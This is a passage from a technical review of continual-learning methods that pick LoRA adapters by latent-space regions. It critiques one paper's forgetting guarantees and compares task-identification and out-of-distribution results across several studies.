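Separate adapters also prevented forgetting completely and had lower perplexity than NIWF on both tasks. But NIWF chooses the adapters itself, whereas separate adapters need a label or another program to identify the task.

The comparison with the other LoRA methods is uneven. NIWF has 323 million trainable weights, compared with 6.6 million for the LoRA baseline. A rank-8 adapter on all seven matrices of every layer would have about 21 million, so the baseline seems to have adapted only some of those matrices. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task, may also be stronger than the table suggests. Zheng et al. (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, report that a version designed for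 LoRA balances old and new tasks better than existing low-rank methods.

Chaudhry also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the lock loss, which keeps the selector steady, perplexity on instructions rose by 30.6 percent after the code training. Without the separation loss, which pushes the tasks apart, it rose by only 0.2 percent, from 4.35 to about 4.36. Replacing the computed coordinates with a fixed random list made the model worse at both tasks, which suggests that choosing adapters to suit the prompt helps.

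The paper reports inconsistent perplexities. For instructions, the table gives 4.35, while a figure caption gives a validation perplexity of 2.49. For code, the table gives 4.62 and the caption about 2.6. The captions fit the reported training losses better, since a loss of 0.95 on code corresponds to a perplexity of 2.59. Chaudhry may have computed the two sets of values over different tokens, for example only the responses in one case and the whole text in the other, but doesn't explain the gap.

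Another figure shows NIWF's forgetting staying at zero as tasks accumulate, although the experiments cover only two tasks. That curve is probably a projection.

### The adapters are free to change

In the training objective, the lock is a penalty with a weight of 5, which the next-token loss can outweigh. Chaudhry nevertheless describes it as a hard constraint and argues that it makes forgetting "structurally impossible".

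A bigger problem is that the penalty applies only to the selector. Suppose that it works perfectly and that an instruction prompt gets exactly the same adapters, with the same weights, as before the code training. If training has changed those adapters from $A_bB_b$ to $A_b'B_b'$, the output of each adapted matrix still changes by

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{b\,\in\,\text{top }8} w_b\,\big(A_b'B_b'-A_bB_b\big)\,x .$$

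The lock doesn't constrain the adapters, although the paper says it does because they can't change their contribution without changing the selector's output. In the paper's equations, the selector computes its scores from $z$ and its own weights, so neither $A_b$ nor $B_b$ appears in the lock loss. The lock loss would stay at zero even if random numbers replaced all the adapters.

The first task would be safe if the second never used the first's adapters. With eight of 16 adapters active, two tasks can avoid sharing any only if, in every layer, code prompts use exactly the eight that instruction prompts leave idle. The objective doesn't require this division, because the separation loss acts on coordinates, and distant coordinates can lead to the same adapters. Chaudhry presents heat maps in which the two tasks activate distinct adapters, and a nearly complete division would explain why the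 perplexity didn't change. A third task would then have no unused adapters and would have to train eight that the other two already use.

Chaudhry suggests adding adapters when the existing ones run out. But the recorded outputs contain scores only for the original 16 adapters. Unless someone extends the lock to the new scores, an added adapter could score highly on old prompts and replace one of the adapters those prompts use.

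Experiments on a similar system show that shared adapters lose old skills. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an image question-answering model on eight tasks in sequence, with a router that selected among LoRA adapters. After each task, they froze the adapters and retrained only the router on the first task, to make the best use of what the adapters still contained. Accuracy on the first task stayed below its original level and fell further as more tasks followed.

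Stabilizing the router also helped, raising average accuracy over the eight tasks from 50.6 to 61.3 percent. Protecting the adapters as well raised it to 65.9 percent. *PASs-MoE* (2026) also finds that larger changes in routing are associated with lower final accuracy on old tasks.

Some of the loss in the image experiments was superficial. After the second task, 70.6 percent of the answers that were right in substance were marked wrong only because the model had started to write "a" instead of "A".

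To protect adapters, Xie and colleagues penalize the change in what they do to earlier inputs. If training changes an adapter's full matrix by $\Delta$, the average squared change in its output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta x\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta\, C\, \Delta^\top\big), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\,[xx^\top] ,$$

where the averages are over inputs from earlier tasks. This requires storing only a compressed version of $C$, not the inputs themselves. NIWF's objective has no comparable term.

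### The coordinates can move

The lock also depends on instruction prompts keeping the coordinates they had when Chaudhry fitted the region. But the coordinate module continues to train on the code prompts, and neither loss prevents the instruction prompts' coordinates from changing.

A simplified module shows how they could move. Let the coordinates be $z = Mh$, where $h$ is a prompt's average hidden state and $M$ is a trainable matrix. If the loss on code prompt $b$ has slope $\delta_b$ with respect to its coordinates, one training step of size $\eta$ on $n$ code prompts moves the coordinates of an instruction prompt $a$ by

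$$\Delta z_a = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{b}\big(h_b^\top h_a\big)\,\delta_b .$$

Palit and colleagues derive the common shift in their own model the same way. Suppose $h_b^\top h_a$ is 0.8 for a code prompt and an instruction prompt, and 1 for two code prompts. If the slopes agree, a step that pushes the code prompts out of the region also moves the instruction prompts 80 percent as far in the same direction. The real module is nonlinear and can learn to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, but the objective doesn't require it to keep the instruction prompts in place.

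Freezing the coordinate module after the first task wouldn't fully solve this, because the first pass apparently runs with whichever adapters the selector chooses when the coordinates are zero. If the code training changes those adapters, it also changes the hidden states that the module receives.

Other work on learning tasks in sequence addresses the same problem. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) explains that stored class means go out of date when the network that computes the codes changes, and that they can't be recomputed without old examples. New inputs then tend to match the most recently learned classes. *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (2024) found that the class means had moved but the features needed for old tasks had mostly survived, and its method learns a correction for the movement.

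The obvious check for NIWF is to count how many held-out instruction prompts still fall inside their region after the code training. Chaudhry doesn't report this count, though computing it would require only the stored mean, covariance matrix and threshold.

### Between the anchors and beyond the threshold

Even for prompts whose coordinates don't change, the lock applies only at the 256 anchor points, which are sparse in a 64-dimensional region. If the coordinates are Gaussian, a typical instruction prompt is about 9 units from its nearest anchor after whitening, compared with 8 units from the mean.

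The selector can change at such points without any penalty. It has three weight matrices, and the last one, $W_3$, receives 256 numbers, so $F(z) = W_3\,g(z)$, where $g$ stands for the first two layers. Put the 256 vectors $g(a_j)$ side by side in a square matrix $G$ and the recorded outputs in a matrix $R$. The lock loss is zero if

$$W_3\,G = R .$$

If training changes the first two layers, $G$ becomes a new matrix $G'$. If $G'$ is invertible, setting $W_3 = R\,G'^{-1}$ makes the lock loss exactly zero again. The selector can therefore still reproduce every recorded output with almost any values for the 81,920 weights in the first two matrices, but its scores between the anchors can change with those weights.

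Training is unlikely to favor such changes, and a selector that stays the same at 256 points will probably stay similar at many others. The ablation suggests that this happened here. But a similar selector may still choose different adapters, because only the eight with the highest scores are active. If the eighth and ninth scores for a prompt are nearly equal, a tiny change in either can replace one adapter with another.

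There are no anchors beyond the threshold, where 200 of the instruction prompts lay when Chaudhry set it. The separation loss stops pushing code prompts away once their distance exceeds $\tau+m$, so they can end up in the same places as these 200 prompts, and the selector can adapt to the code prompts there.

Excluding some prompts doesn't seem to have done much damage in the experiment. If 5 percent of the instruction text had fallen back to the untrained model's perplexity of 8.92, the overall figure would have risen from 4.35 to 4.51. The table shows no rise, so any loss on the excluded prompts was too small to affect the average. Measuring perplexity on those prompts alone would be a more sensitive test, and would matter more for a task whose unusual prompts are the important ones.

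### Designs with firmer guarantees

NIWF's lock resembles an earlier method by von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019), in *Continual learning with hypernetworks*. A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. Theirs receives a short learned code $e_t$ for task $t$ and outputs all the weights that the second network needs for that task. When it learns task $T$, a penalty holds its outputs for the earlier codes in place:

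$$\frac{\beta}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big\|f(e_t,\Theta^*)-f(e_t,\Theta)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\Theta^*$ and $\Theta$ are the hypernetwork's weights before and during the new training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The formula is almost the same as the lock loss, but if this penalty reaches zero, the old tasks are preserved. The output contains every weight the second network uses, so no shared adapters remain outside the penalty. The code $e_t$ is also stored, so it can't drift, and a single point per task is enough. The method forgot very little over a sequence of 100 digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels in a different order. However, the system must be given the task or infer it from the input, and a wrong guess produces the wrong weights.

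A simpler solution is to freeze each task's adapters once they are trained. *Brainstacks* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) does this for subjects such as chat, code and mathematics. Its router takes hidden states from the original model as input, with every adapter switched off, so later adapters can't change that input. When only the chat adapters are active, training later adapters leaves performance on chat exactly as it was.

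But the guarantee doesn't cover the choice of adapters. Abu Ayyash trains the router after training on all the subjects, so adding another subject would mean retraining the router, which might then choose different adapters for old prompts. Performance deteriorated when all the adapters were active at once. The best adapters for a prompt were often not the ones trained on its subject. The router sent 97 percent of medical prompts to the chat and mathematics adapters, which had not been trained on medical data. A system that always matched a prompt to the region of its own subject would have missed these combinations.

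Separating the tasks' codes protects the tasks less than freezing their weights does. *Meta-UCF* (Xiao et al.) trains the codes of different tasks to point in nearly perpendicular directions and generates the adapters from those codes. This reduced forgetting by 13 percent compared with the strongest LoRA baseline.

### What the coordinate figures show

The histogram of Mahalanobis distances is much better evidence of how far apart the tasks are than Chaudhry's t-SNE plot, where neither the two clean clusters nor the ellipse around one of them can show that distance. The histogram uses all 64 latent coordinates, and the held-out code prompts lie well beyond the threshold. The coordinate module must therefore have learned a rule for telling the two collections apart that works on new examples.

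The separation loss trained the module to follow that rule. The loss falls to zero once every code prompt is beyond $\tau+m$, so the histogram mainly confirms that training succeeded. The same loss could probably separate prompts with an even number of words from those with an odd number, if the module could learn to tell them apart, but that wouldn't show that the model has a separate region for each.

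A large Mahalanobis distance may also correspond to a very small change in the coordinates, which range from −1 to 1. The separation loss is steepest in directions where the instruction prompts hardly vary. If their standard deviation in some direction is 0.01, moving a code prompt 0.1 from their mean in that direction gives it a distance of 10.

The selector first subtracts the average of the 64 coordinates from each of them and divides the results by the coordinates' standard deviation. Halving all the coordinates, or adding the same amount to each, therefore leaves the choice of adapters practically unchanged. A code prompt could leave the instruction region through such a change and keep the same adapters.

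One could test whether the model separates the tasks without the separation loss by passing code prompts through the system after the instruction training, before any code training, and plotting the same histogram. The run without the separation loss would also help, but Chaudhry reports how much that run forgot and not where its code prompts fell. The loss was unnecessary if those prompts already fell outside the region. If they fell inside, the tasks shared a region with almost no forgetting, which would undermine the reason for keeping them apart.

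### The author's own limits

Chaudhry acknowledges that two tasks on one 7-billion-parameter model are too few to confirm that the method scales, and calls for tests with dozens of tasks and much larger models. He also notes that the method assumes each task's coordinates follow a Gaussian distribution, which may not hold for a task whose coordinates form several clusters. He adds that running every prompt twice doubles the response time.

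The paper gives two optimistic estimates of how many tasks would fit. The text describes the number of separate ellipsoids that fit in 64 dimensions as astronomical, while the space supports dozens of regions according to a caption. Neither estimate matters if the adapters run out first, which could happen at the third task.

No replication, revised version, public code or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

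## How well do regions identify the right task and exclude unfamiliar inputs?

Regions are often good at identifying the right task among those a system knows, but much worse at detecting inputs that belong to none of those tasks. In one test on photographs, the true task ranked first out of 20 for 88 percent of inputs. A Mahalanobis distance built from nearly the same statistics had an AUROC of only 72 percent for detecting images from new classes.

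Picking a task only requires comparing an input's distances to the task regions, so a change that adds the same amount to every distance does not affect the choice. The same change can affect whether an input is excluded as unfamiliar, because that decision compares distance with a threshold.

### The best possible choice between two tasks

Suppose that two equally likely tasks are Gaussian, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The Mahalanobis distance between their means is

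$$D = \sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)} .$$

The most accurate rule assigns each input to the task whose mean has the smaller Mahalanobis distance. After whitening, both clouds are round with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the boundary runs halfway between the means. An input ends up on the wrong side only if it strays more than $D/2$ from its own mean toward the other one, which happens with probability

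$$\Phi(-D/2) ,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below $x$. The error is 16 percent at $D = 2$ and 2.3 percent at $D = 4$. No other rule that uses the same coordinates can do better.

The number of coordinates has a large effect on exclusion, even though it doesn't appear in this formula. The table shows how many of the other task's inputs a region would admit in 64 dimensions if it admits 95 percent of its own task's inputs.

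| Distance between means | Inputs assigned to the wrong task | Other task's inputs inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 90% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 62% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 16% |

When the two tasks' means are a distance of 4 apart, a system that chooses between the tasks is right almost 98 percent of the time, but a region meant to exclude one task admits most of that task's inputs. The difference comes from the 63 directions perpendicular to the line between the means. They add the same amount to an input's squared distance from either mean, so they don't affect the choice. But they make the distance from a single mean vary so much that an offset of 4 is hard to detect.

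Each additional task adds another way to misclassify an input. If 20 equally likely Gaussian tasks have means that are all 4 standard deviations apart, even the best possible rule picks the wrong task 19 percent of the time.

### Tasks that stay separable after the output layer forgets them

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, used this distance to measure how separable old tasks remain while a network learns new ones. They trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks and replayed a stored sample of old examples during later training. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on old tasks, both for the network's own output and for a new linear classifier trained on the frozen final-layer codes. Kim and colleagues also used such a classifier, with language models.

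Replaying a small sample of old examples was enough to keep the codes largely separable, but the output layer needed a far larger sample. The gap between the two measures closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. In one experiment, a network learned CIFAR-100 in four tasks of 25 classes, with codes of only ten numbers and 5 percent of the old examples replayed. When it had to choose among all the classes, its output accuracy on old tasks fell by 52.3 points, and the new classifier's accuracy fell by 26.2. Roughly half of the loss was therefore in the output layer, although the codes had deteriorated too. The codes of networks pretrained on other images lost almost no separability.

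The mathematical analysis doesn't use the distance itself. It uses a lower bound on the squared distance,

$$\frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)} ,$$

and shows, under a simplified model of replay, that this ratio stays above zero however long training continues, provided that the network replays some old examples. The bound can be very loose. For two tasks in 64 whitened coordinates with $D = 4$, it equals 0.125, while the quantity it bounds is 8. (That quantity is 8 rather than 16 because Lanzillotta and colleagues divide by the sum of the two covariance matrices. The error formula above needs the common covariance.) A low ratio is therefore no proof that two tasks overlap.

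Their explanation of why the output layer fails also applies to task regions fitted to the few stored examples. These examples gather tightly around their class means, so many different boundaries classify them perfectly, but most of those boundaries misclassify other examples of the old tasks. The means of the stored examples also lie too far out. An LDA classifier that the researchers built from the stored examples' means and covariance did worse than the network's own output. The linear classifier that did well had access to all the old data, which a deployed system might no longer have. The codes therefore still contain information about the tasks, but a region fitted only to the stored examples may not capture it.

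Without any replay, old tasks became hard to tell from tasks the network had never seen. The means of both old and unseen classes were close to zero when projected onto the directions that distinguish the current classes. A detector that relies on those directions could flag an input as unfamiliar even though the network once handled it well.

### Choosing among adapters with a shared covariance

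Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026), in *The Geometry Is the Memory*, tested task identification directly. Their system, ContLoRA, adds one LoRA adapter per task to a frozen vision transformer and has to choose adapters for each image without a task label. They split three image datasets into tasks by assigning classes at random: CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes, and ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of objects) and CUB-200 (bird species) each into ten tasks of 20 classes.

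ContLoRA stores a 768-number mean latent code for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, with a shrinkage of 0.1. A task's density is an equal mixture of its classes' Gaussians. For each image, the three tasks with the highest density contribute their adapters, each at one third strength. The image then goes through the network again, and a classifier covering all the classes makes the prediction. A comparison version replaces these densities with a separate mixture of 100 Gaussians per task, fitted without class labels and with diagonal covariances.

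| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True task ranked first, shared covariance | 88.0% | 69.7% | 89.7% |
| True task ranked first, separate mixtures | 83.4% | 46.7% | 77.1% |
| True task in the top three, shared covariance | 96.2% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| True task in the top three, separate mixtures | 93.5% | 65.7% | 92.4% |
| Final accuracy, shared covariance | 88.6% | 73.3% | 87.0% |
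| Final accuracy, separate mixtures | 88.7% | 72.7% | 87.0% |
| Final accuracy, true task's adapter only | 96.9% | 86.2% | 89.8% |

The simpler model identified the task better on all three collections, using between an eighth and a third of the storage. One reason is that the mixtures overfit. A mixture of 100 Gaussians has over 150,000 parameters per task, while a CIFAR-100 task has 2,500 training images, or 25 per Gaussian. Some Gaussians ended up covering just a few images, and the mixtures fitted their training images much better than new ones. The simpler model's shared covariance matrix is estimated from the images of every task.

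Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the shared covariance helped most on ImageNet-R, which has about four times as many images per Gaussian as CUB-200. The shared model also uses class labels, which seem to account for most of the gain on CUB-200. The mixtures reached 77.1 percent there, and a model with one Gaussian per class and no correlations between coordinates reached 87.6 percent. The shared covariance, which includes those correlations, reached 89.7 percent.

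Heidari and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of picking the wrong task. It is the sum of the overlaps between the true task's fitted density and every other task's, plus a term for how poorly the fitted density matches the real inputs. The bound is too loose to be very useful with many tasks. For the 20 Gaussian tasks that lie 4 apart, it is about 86 percent, while the actual error is 19 percent.

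### Why better identification barely changed accuracy

On ImageNet-R, using the shared covariance added 23 percentage points to the proportion of images whose true task ranked first, and 0.6 points to final accuracy. On the other two datasets, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

ContLoRA can classify an image correctly even with the wrong task's adapter. When it used only the top-ranked adapter, it classified 71.1 percent of ImageNet-R images correctly but identified the right task for 69.7 percent. The final classifier covers all the classes, and a wrong adapter may change an image's code too little to affect the answer.

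How the system combines adapters probably matters too. Even when the right adapter is among the three, it acts at one third of its strength alongside two wrong ones. With only the true task's adapter, at full strength, accuracy on ImageNet-R was 12.8 points higher than with the standard system. Both wrong choices and blending contribute to that gap, and blending less didn't remove it. In one attempt, the system scored the classes of each of the three shortlisted tasks with that task's own adapter at full strength, and accuracy fell by about two points.

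On ImageNet-R, a comparison system that added up all its adapters for every image reached 75.2 percent accuracy, ahead of the 73.3 percent for ContLoRA, which chooses among its adapters, although the comparison system also kept old latent codes to retrain its classifier. It trailed ContLoRA on CIFAR-100, with 84.6 percent, and, slightly, on CUB-200. Task identification rates are a poor substitute for measuring final accuracy, and evaluations of region-based adapter selection should include a system that doesn't select adapters.

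### The same statistics on unseen classes

To test exclusion, Heidari and colleagues treated 80 CIFAR-100 classes and 160 ImageNet-R classes as known and used images from the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. They compared six scores, all computed from the frozen network's codes.

| Score | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | ImageNet-R: AUROC | ImageNet-R: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 72.2% | 76.6% | 59.6% | 89.3% |
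| Relative Mahalanobis | 88.7% | 55.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| Highest task density (separate mixtures) | 75.6% | 73.8% | 60.5% | 90.9% |
| Highest density minus the other tasks' average | 85.7% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 89.8% |
| Outputs of a linear classifier (energy) | 89.5% | 53.1% | 74.3% | 88.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.8% | 86.1% | 53.5% | 93.0% |

The plain Mahalanobis score uses class means and a shared covariance matrix, as ContLoRA does to identify tasks. On CIFAR-100, the means and matrix identify the right task out of 20 for 88 percent of images but fail to detect 77 percent of unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-R, every score accepted about 80 percent or more of the unfamiliar images. These figures may slightly overstate performance, because the researchers set each threshold from the scores of the known test images rather than from a calibration set.

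Subtracting a background distance, as the relative Mahalanobis score does, raised the AUROC by about 17 points on both collections. The unfamiliar images were all closely related to the known classes, coming from the same collection and sharing the same style. Ren and colleagues found that subtracting a background distance helps in this situation. With 80 known classes, the relative distance can use at most 79 of the code's 768 directions. That was evidently enough for these images, but the test did not include very different ones.

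The score in the fourth row uses the known tasks as its background. For each task, it takes the log density and subtracts the average log density over the other tasks. Suppose that one image has log densities of −100, −110 and −112 under three tasks, and another has −90, −91 and −92. The second image looks more familiar on the raw scores, because its best value is −90. After the subtraction, the first image scores 11 and the second only 1.5, because the first clearly resembles one task more than the others, while the second fits all three about equally well. The subtraction never changes the ranking of tasks for a given image, so it affects comparisons between images but not task identification. The score has to be recalibrated whenever the system adds a task, because the average then changes for all the old tasks.

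In a separate test with conformal thresholds, the researchers used this subtraction to classify images as known or novel. Balanced accuracy, which would be 50 percent for random guessing, was 57.3 percent on CIFAR-100, 57.8 percent on ImageNet-R and 86.6 percent on CUB-200.

Heidari and colleagues warn that finding the most likely task first, and then checking only that task's region, breaks the conformal guarantee. For example, suppose two tasks both have a mean of 0 on one coordinate, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input from the broad task that lands at 2.1 has a higher density under the narrow task, so the system checks the narrow task's region. The 95 percent region for that task ends at 1.96, so the system rejects the input, even though it is well inside the broad task's region. To keep the guarantee, the system has to check every region and reject an input only if it is outside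 all of them.

### Language tasks and averaged word vectors

*Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for language. A fixed table turns each token into a list of numbers before the language model's first layer. Latent-LoRA averages these lists over the prompt and fits five Gaussians to each task's averages, again with one covariance matrix shared by all tasks. It then computes each task's probability from the densities and blends the tasks' adapters in proportion to these probabilities.

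The regions can't drift as the model learns new tasks, because the table never changes. In Chaudhry's weight-field system, the coordinates can drift because the module that produces them continues to train.

The tests used two sets of 15 tasks and five models with up to 13 billion parameters. On SuperNI, which includes summarization, dialogue and question answering, the correct task received a probability close to 1 for nearly every prompt. On the other set, Long Sequence, most tasks did well, but the probabilities for a few varied much more. Long Sequence includes four sentiment tasks, two of them on film reviews. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail to separate tasks with heavily overlapping inputs, such as two kinds of sentiment analysis. They report the task probabilities only as box plots and give no overall identification rate to compare with ContLoRA's.

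Choosing adapters clearly worked better than adding them all up. With T5-Large, it raised average performance on SuperNI from 33.3 to 48.6 percent for one order of the tasks and from 35.9 to 49.8 percent for another. On Long Sequence, the gain was between 7 and 10 points.

Latent-LoRA represents a prompt as an average of entries from a fixed table. This average does not depend on word order, and no layer of the network has processed it, so Latent-LoRA identifies tasks by their vocabulary and standard phrases. Its success therefore reflects differences between the prompts more than anything the model has computed. This is a good way to choose an adapter, but it would fail for two tasks that use the same words for different purposes.

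Latent-LoRA also can't flag unfamiliar prompts. Its task probabilities always add up to 1, so a prompt that is extremely unlikely under every known task still gets assigned. If the log densities under two tasks are −1,000 and −1,010, the first task gets a probability of 99.995 percent, the same as if they were −10 and −20. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues didn't test prompts from outside the 15 tasks.

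### Voting over a batch

*Learning Representations for Parameter-Free Retrieval in Continual Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Models* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) computes the codes with the adapters switched on. Its system, PROTEUS, runs each image through the network once per adapter and compares each code with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to that adapter's own task. For a Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Lambda$, the score is the code's squared Mahalanobis distance plus $\log|\Lambda|$, and PROTEUS picks the task with the lowest score. Training encourages new adapters to respond to different directions from old ones, which makes the tasks' codes easier to tell apart.

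The reported identification rates are very high, but they are for batches of test images that all belong to the same task. The method predicts a task for each image and assigns the whole batch to the task predicted most often. An appendix gives the rates for single images.

| Collection | Number of tasks | Single images | Batches | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 76.1% | 99.1% | 8 |
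| ImageNet-R | 10 | 66.5% | 98.3% | 32 |
| ImageNet-A | 10 | 43.3% | 87.4% | 24 |
| VTAB5T | 5 | 96.5% | 100% | 8 |

Le and colleagues prove that if a single image is wrong with probability $p < 1/2$, then a batch of $B$ independent images is wrong with probability at most

$$\big(4p(1-p)\big)^{B/2} .$$

For ImageNet-R, this gives an error of at most 16 percent, and the observed error was under 2 percent. For ImageNet-A, $p$ is over one half, so the bound gives no useful limit. Voting still worked fairly well there because the right task needs only more votes than any other task, not a majority, and the wrong votes were spread over nine tasks.

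Batches are realistic if one user sends many requests of the same kind. For a service that receives mixed requests one at a time, the single-image rates should apply. Those are no better than ContLoRA's, which identified the right task for 69.7 percent of ImageNet-R images and, with twice as many tasks, 88.0 percent of CIFAR-100 images. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the network and different splits, but it gives no sign that computing codes with every adapter improves identification. Doing so also takes longer as tasks are added. For a batch of 32 images, identification took 0.16 seconds with one task and 1.48 seconds with ten.

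Comparing densities from different spaces is also risky. If one adapter made all its codes half as long, the distances would stay the same after refitting, but $\log|\Lambda|$ would fall by about 1,065 for 768-dimensional codes, and that adapter would win nearly every vote. All the adapters modify the same network, which probably keeps their codes on similar scales. ContLoRA and Latent-LoRA avoid the problem by comparing all tasks in one fixed space.

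### Does leaving a region signal failure?

A model can place an input in the right region and still give a wrong answer. Le and colleagues tested three older methods that choose a set of trained prompts for each batch on VTAB-1k-5T, a benchmark whose five tasks come from entirely different image collections. All three identified the task of every batch correctly, but their final accuracies were 25.4, 28.2 and 49.7 percent. PROTEUS identified the task for 99.6 percent of batches and reached 54.0 percent accuracy. Identifying an image's task did not help if the component trained for that task was poor. ContLoRA also gave some correct answers while using the wrong adapter.

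Unfamiliarity is therefore only one cause of failure, and a robot monitor such as VLA-FAIL can warn only of failures that come with unusual codes. Suppose a robot attempts a task 1,000 times, 800 in familiar scenes and 200 in unfamiliar ones. It fails in 10 percent of the familiar scenes and half of the unfamiliar ones, for 180 failures in total. A very good region flags 90 percent of the unfamiliar scenes and only 5 percent of the familiar ones. If distance doesn't help predict failure within either group, the region raises 220 alarms and catches 94 failures. It misses almost half of the failures, and more than half of its alarms are false. Flagging every unfamiliar scene would catch only ten more failures.

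To predict failure, it makes more sense to fit the region only to successful attempts and test whether it excludes recorded failures. If successes and failures have similar latent coordinates, their distances will overlap and no threshold will separate them. Even a difference in distance may reflect only difficulty, since long problems tend to fail more often and may also have unusual coordinates. Comparing the region with a simple rule based on length would help show whether it detects errors beyond those that length predicts.

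### What makes a region reliable

The inputs of different tasks have to be distinct, and this seems to matter more than the amount of data. PROTEUS identified single images best on VTAB5T, where each task comes from a different collection, such as pets, flowers or textures. It did worst on ImageNet-A, whose tasks are random groups of classes from one collection of deliberately difficult photographs, even though ImageNet-A had about 600 training images per task and VTAB5T only about 360. Part of the difference comes from having five tasks to choose from instead of ten, but random guessing would be right only 20 percent of the time with five tasks and 10 percent with ten. The result is encouraging for the running example, because instruction and code prompts differ more visibly than two random groups of bird species. The ImageNet-R results are a better guide for an operator separating legal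 summaries from medical ones written in the same format.

The amount of training data matters more when the tasks are close together. CUB-200 has about 600 training images per task, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 768 coordinates, but ContLoRA still identified the right task for nine in ten images by pooling the covariance and using class labels. With few examples, that approach is probably worth trying before a more flexible model. Pooling did not make exclusion reliable, though. On ImageNet-R, the plain Mahalanobis distance was only a little better than guessing at detecting new classes, even with over 19,000 training images from known classes (assuming classes of similar size).

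The choice of background made the largest difference in excluding similar outsiders in these tests, and using a background requires only one more mean and covariance matrix. But a background can also hide inputs that are unusual in other ways, so a system that may receive both kinds of outsider needs the plain distance as a second check. Even the best score on ImageNet-R accepted four out of five images from new classes. A region with this error rate can help choose an adapter, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard against inputs the system was not built to handle.

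## Does a separate region mean that the network computes something separate?

A separate region shows that the hidden states of two tasks differ, but not that the network computes something separate for each. The difference may come from the wording of the prompts, or the network may process both tasks the same way in different parts of the space. To find out whether a region matters to the computation, researchers have to move hidden states and check whether the output changes as predicted. Experiments on small transformers have shown this effect clearly, but the evidence for large language models is weaker.

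### When the prompts themselves differ

A hidden state reflects a prompt's topic, format, length and vocabulary as well as what the user wants done. Averaging hidden states over a prompt's tokens can turn even a slight difference in vocabulary into a wide gap. Suppose the tokens of code prompts lie 0.3 standard deviations farther along some direction than those of instruction prompts. If the tokens vary independently, averaging over 256 of them divides the standard deviation by 16, so the averages are 4.8 of these smaller standard deviations apart. Real tokens don't vary independently, so the gap is smaller, but a region can still look well separated when few individual tokens identify the task.

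Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for signs that a language model's answer is correct. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct questions from seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and mathematical word problems. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of each answer and trained linear probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. In a t-SNE plot, the states grouped mainly by dataset and only secondarily by whether the answer was right. An ellipsoid fitted to one dataset's right answers would therefore mostly distinguish that dataset's answers from those of other datasets. It would probably include many of that dataset's wrong answers and exclude right answers to other kinds of question.

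The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Azizian and colleagues conclude that the model represents truth differently for each task. They may be right, but probes can be nearly perpendicular even if right and wrong answers differ in exactly the same way in both datasets.

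Suppose the difference between the two means is (1, 1) in each dataset. In one dataset the variances are 1 and 100, and in the other they are 100 and 1. LDA then gives the directions (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.02. A probe that uses the first direction has an AUROC of 76 percent on its own dataset and 53 percent on the other. The datasets differ only in their variances, and differences in topic and format could easily cause that.

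### Puzzles that look alike

Comparing inputs that look similar can rule out some of these explanations. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison with 1,600 grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the model must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to new grids. A program builds each puzzle from a layout of objects, a selector that picks some of them, and an action such as recolouring or moving them.

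The researchers recorded hidden states of the language model Qwen3.5-27B at the end of the third pair and averaged them over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. They then measured how often a puzzle was closer to one with the same action than to one with a different action, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. The early layers grouped puzzles mainly by layout. Grouping by action grew stronger with depth and peaked at 73.4 percent in layer 39, where grouping by layout was at 62.5 percent.

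Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, so the researchers repeated the test using only comparisons where the same-action and different-action puzzles had the same type of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. Under the strictest matching, the peak fell only to 71.6 percent. The visual features alone gave 59.96 percent. Most of the grouping by action in the middle layers therefore seems to come from something other than the measured features, although visual matching had a larger effect in the early and late layers.

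This is good evidence that the model represents the action, but it doesn't show that the model uses the representation to solve the puzzle. Mondorf and colleagues call their result correlational because they did not alter any hidden states. The model solved at least one of ten test grids for 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten for only 23 percent, so grouping by action does not guarantee that the model applies the rule reliably.

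### Well-separated clusters in the wrong layers

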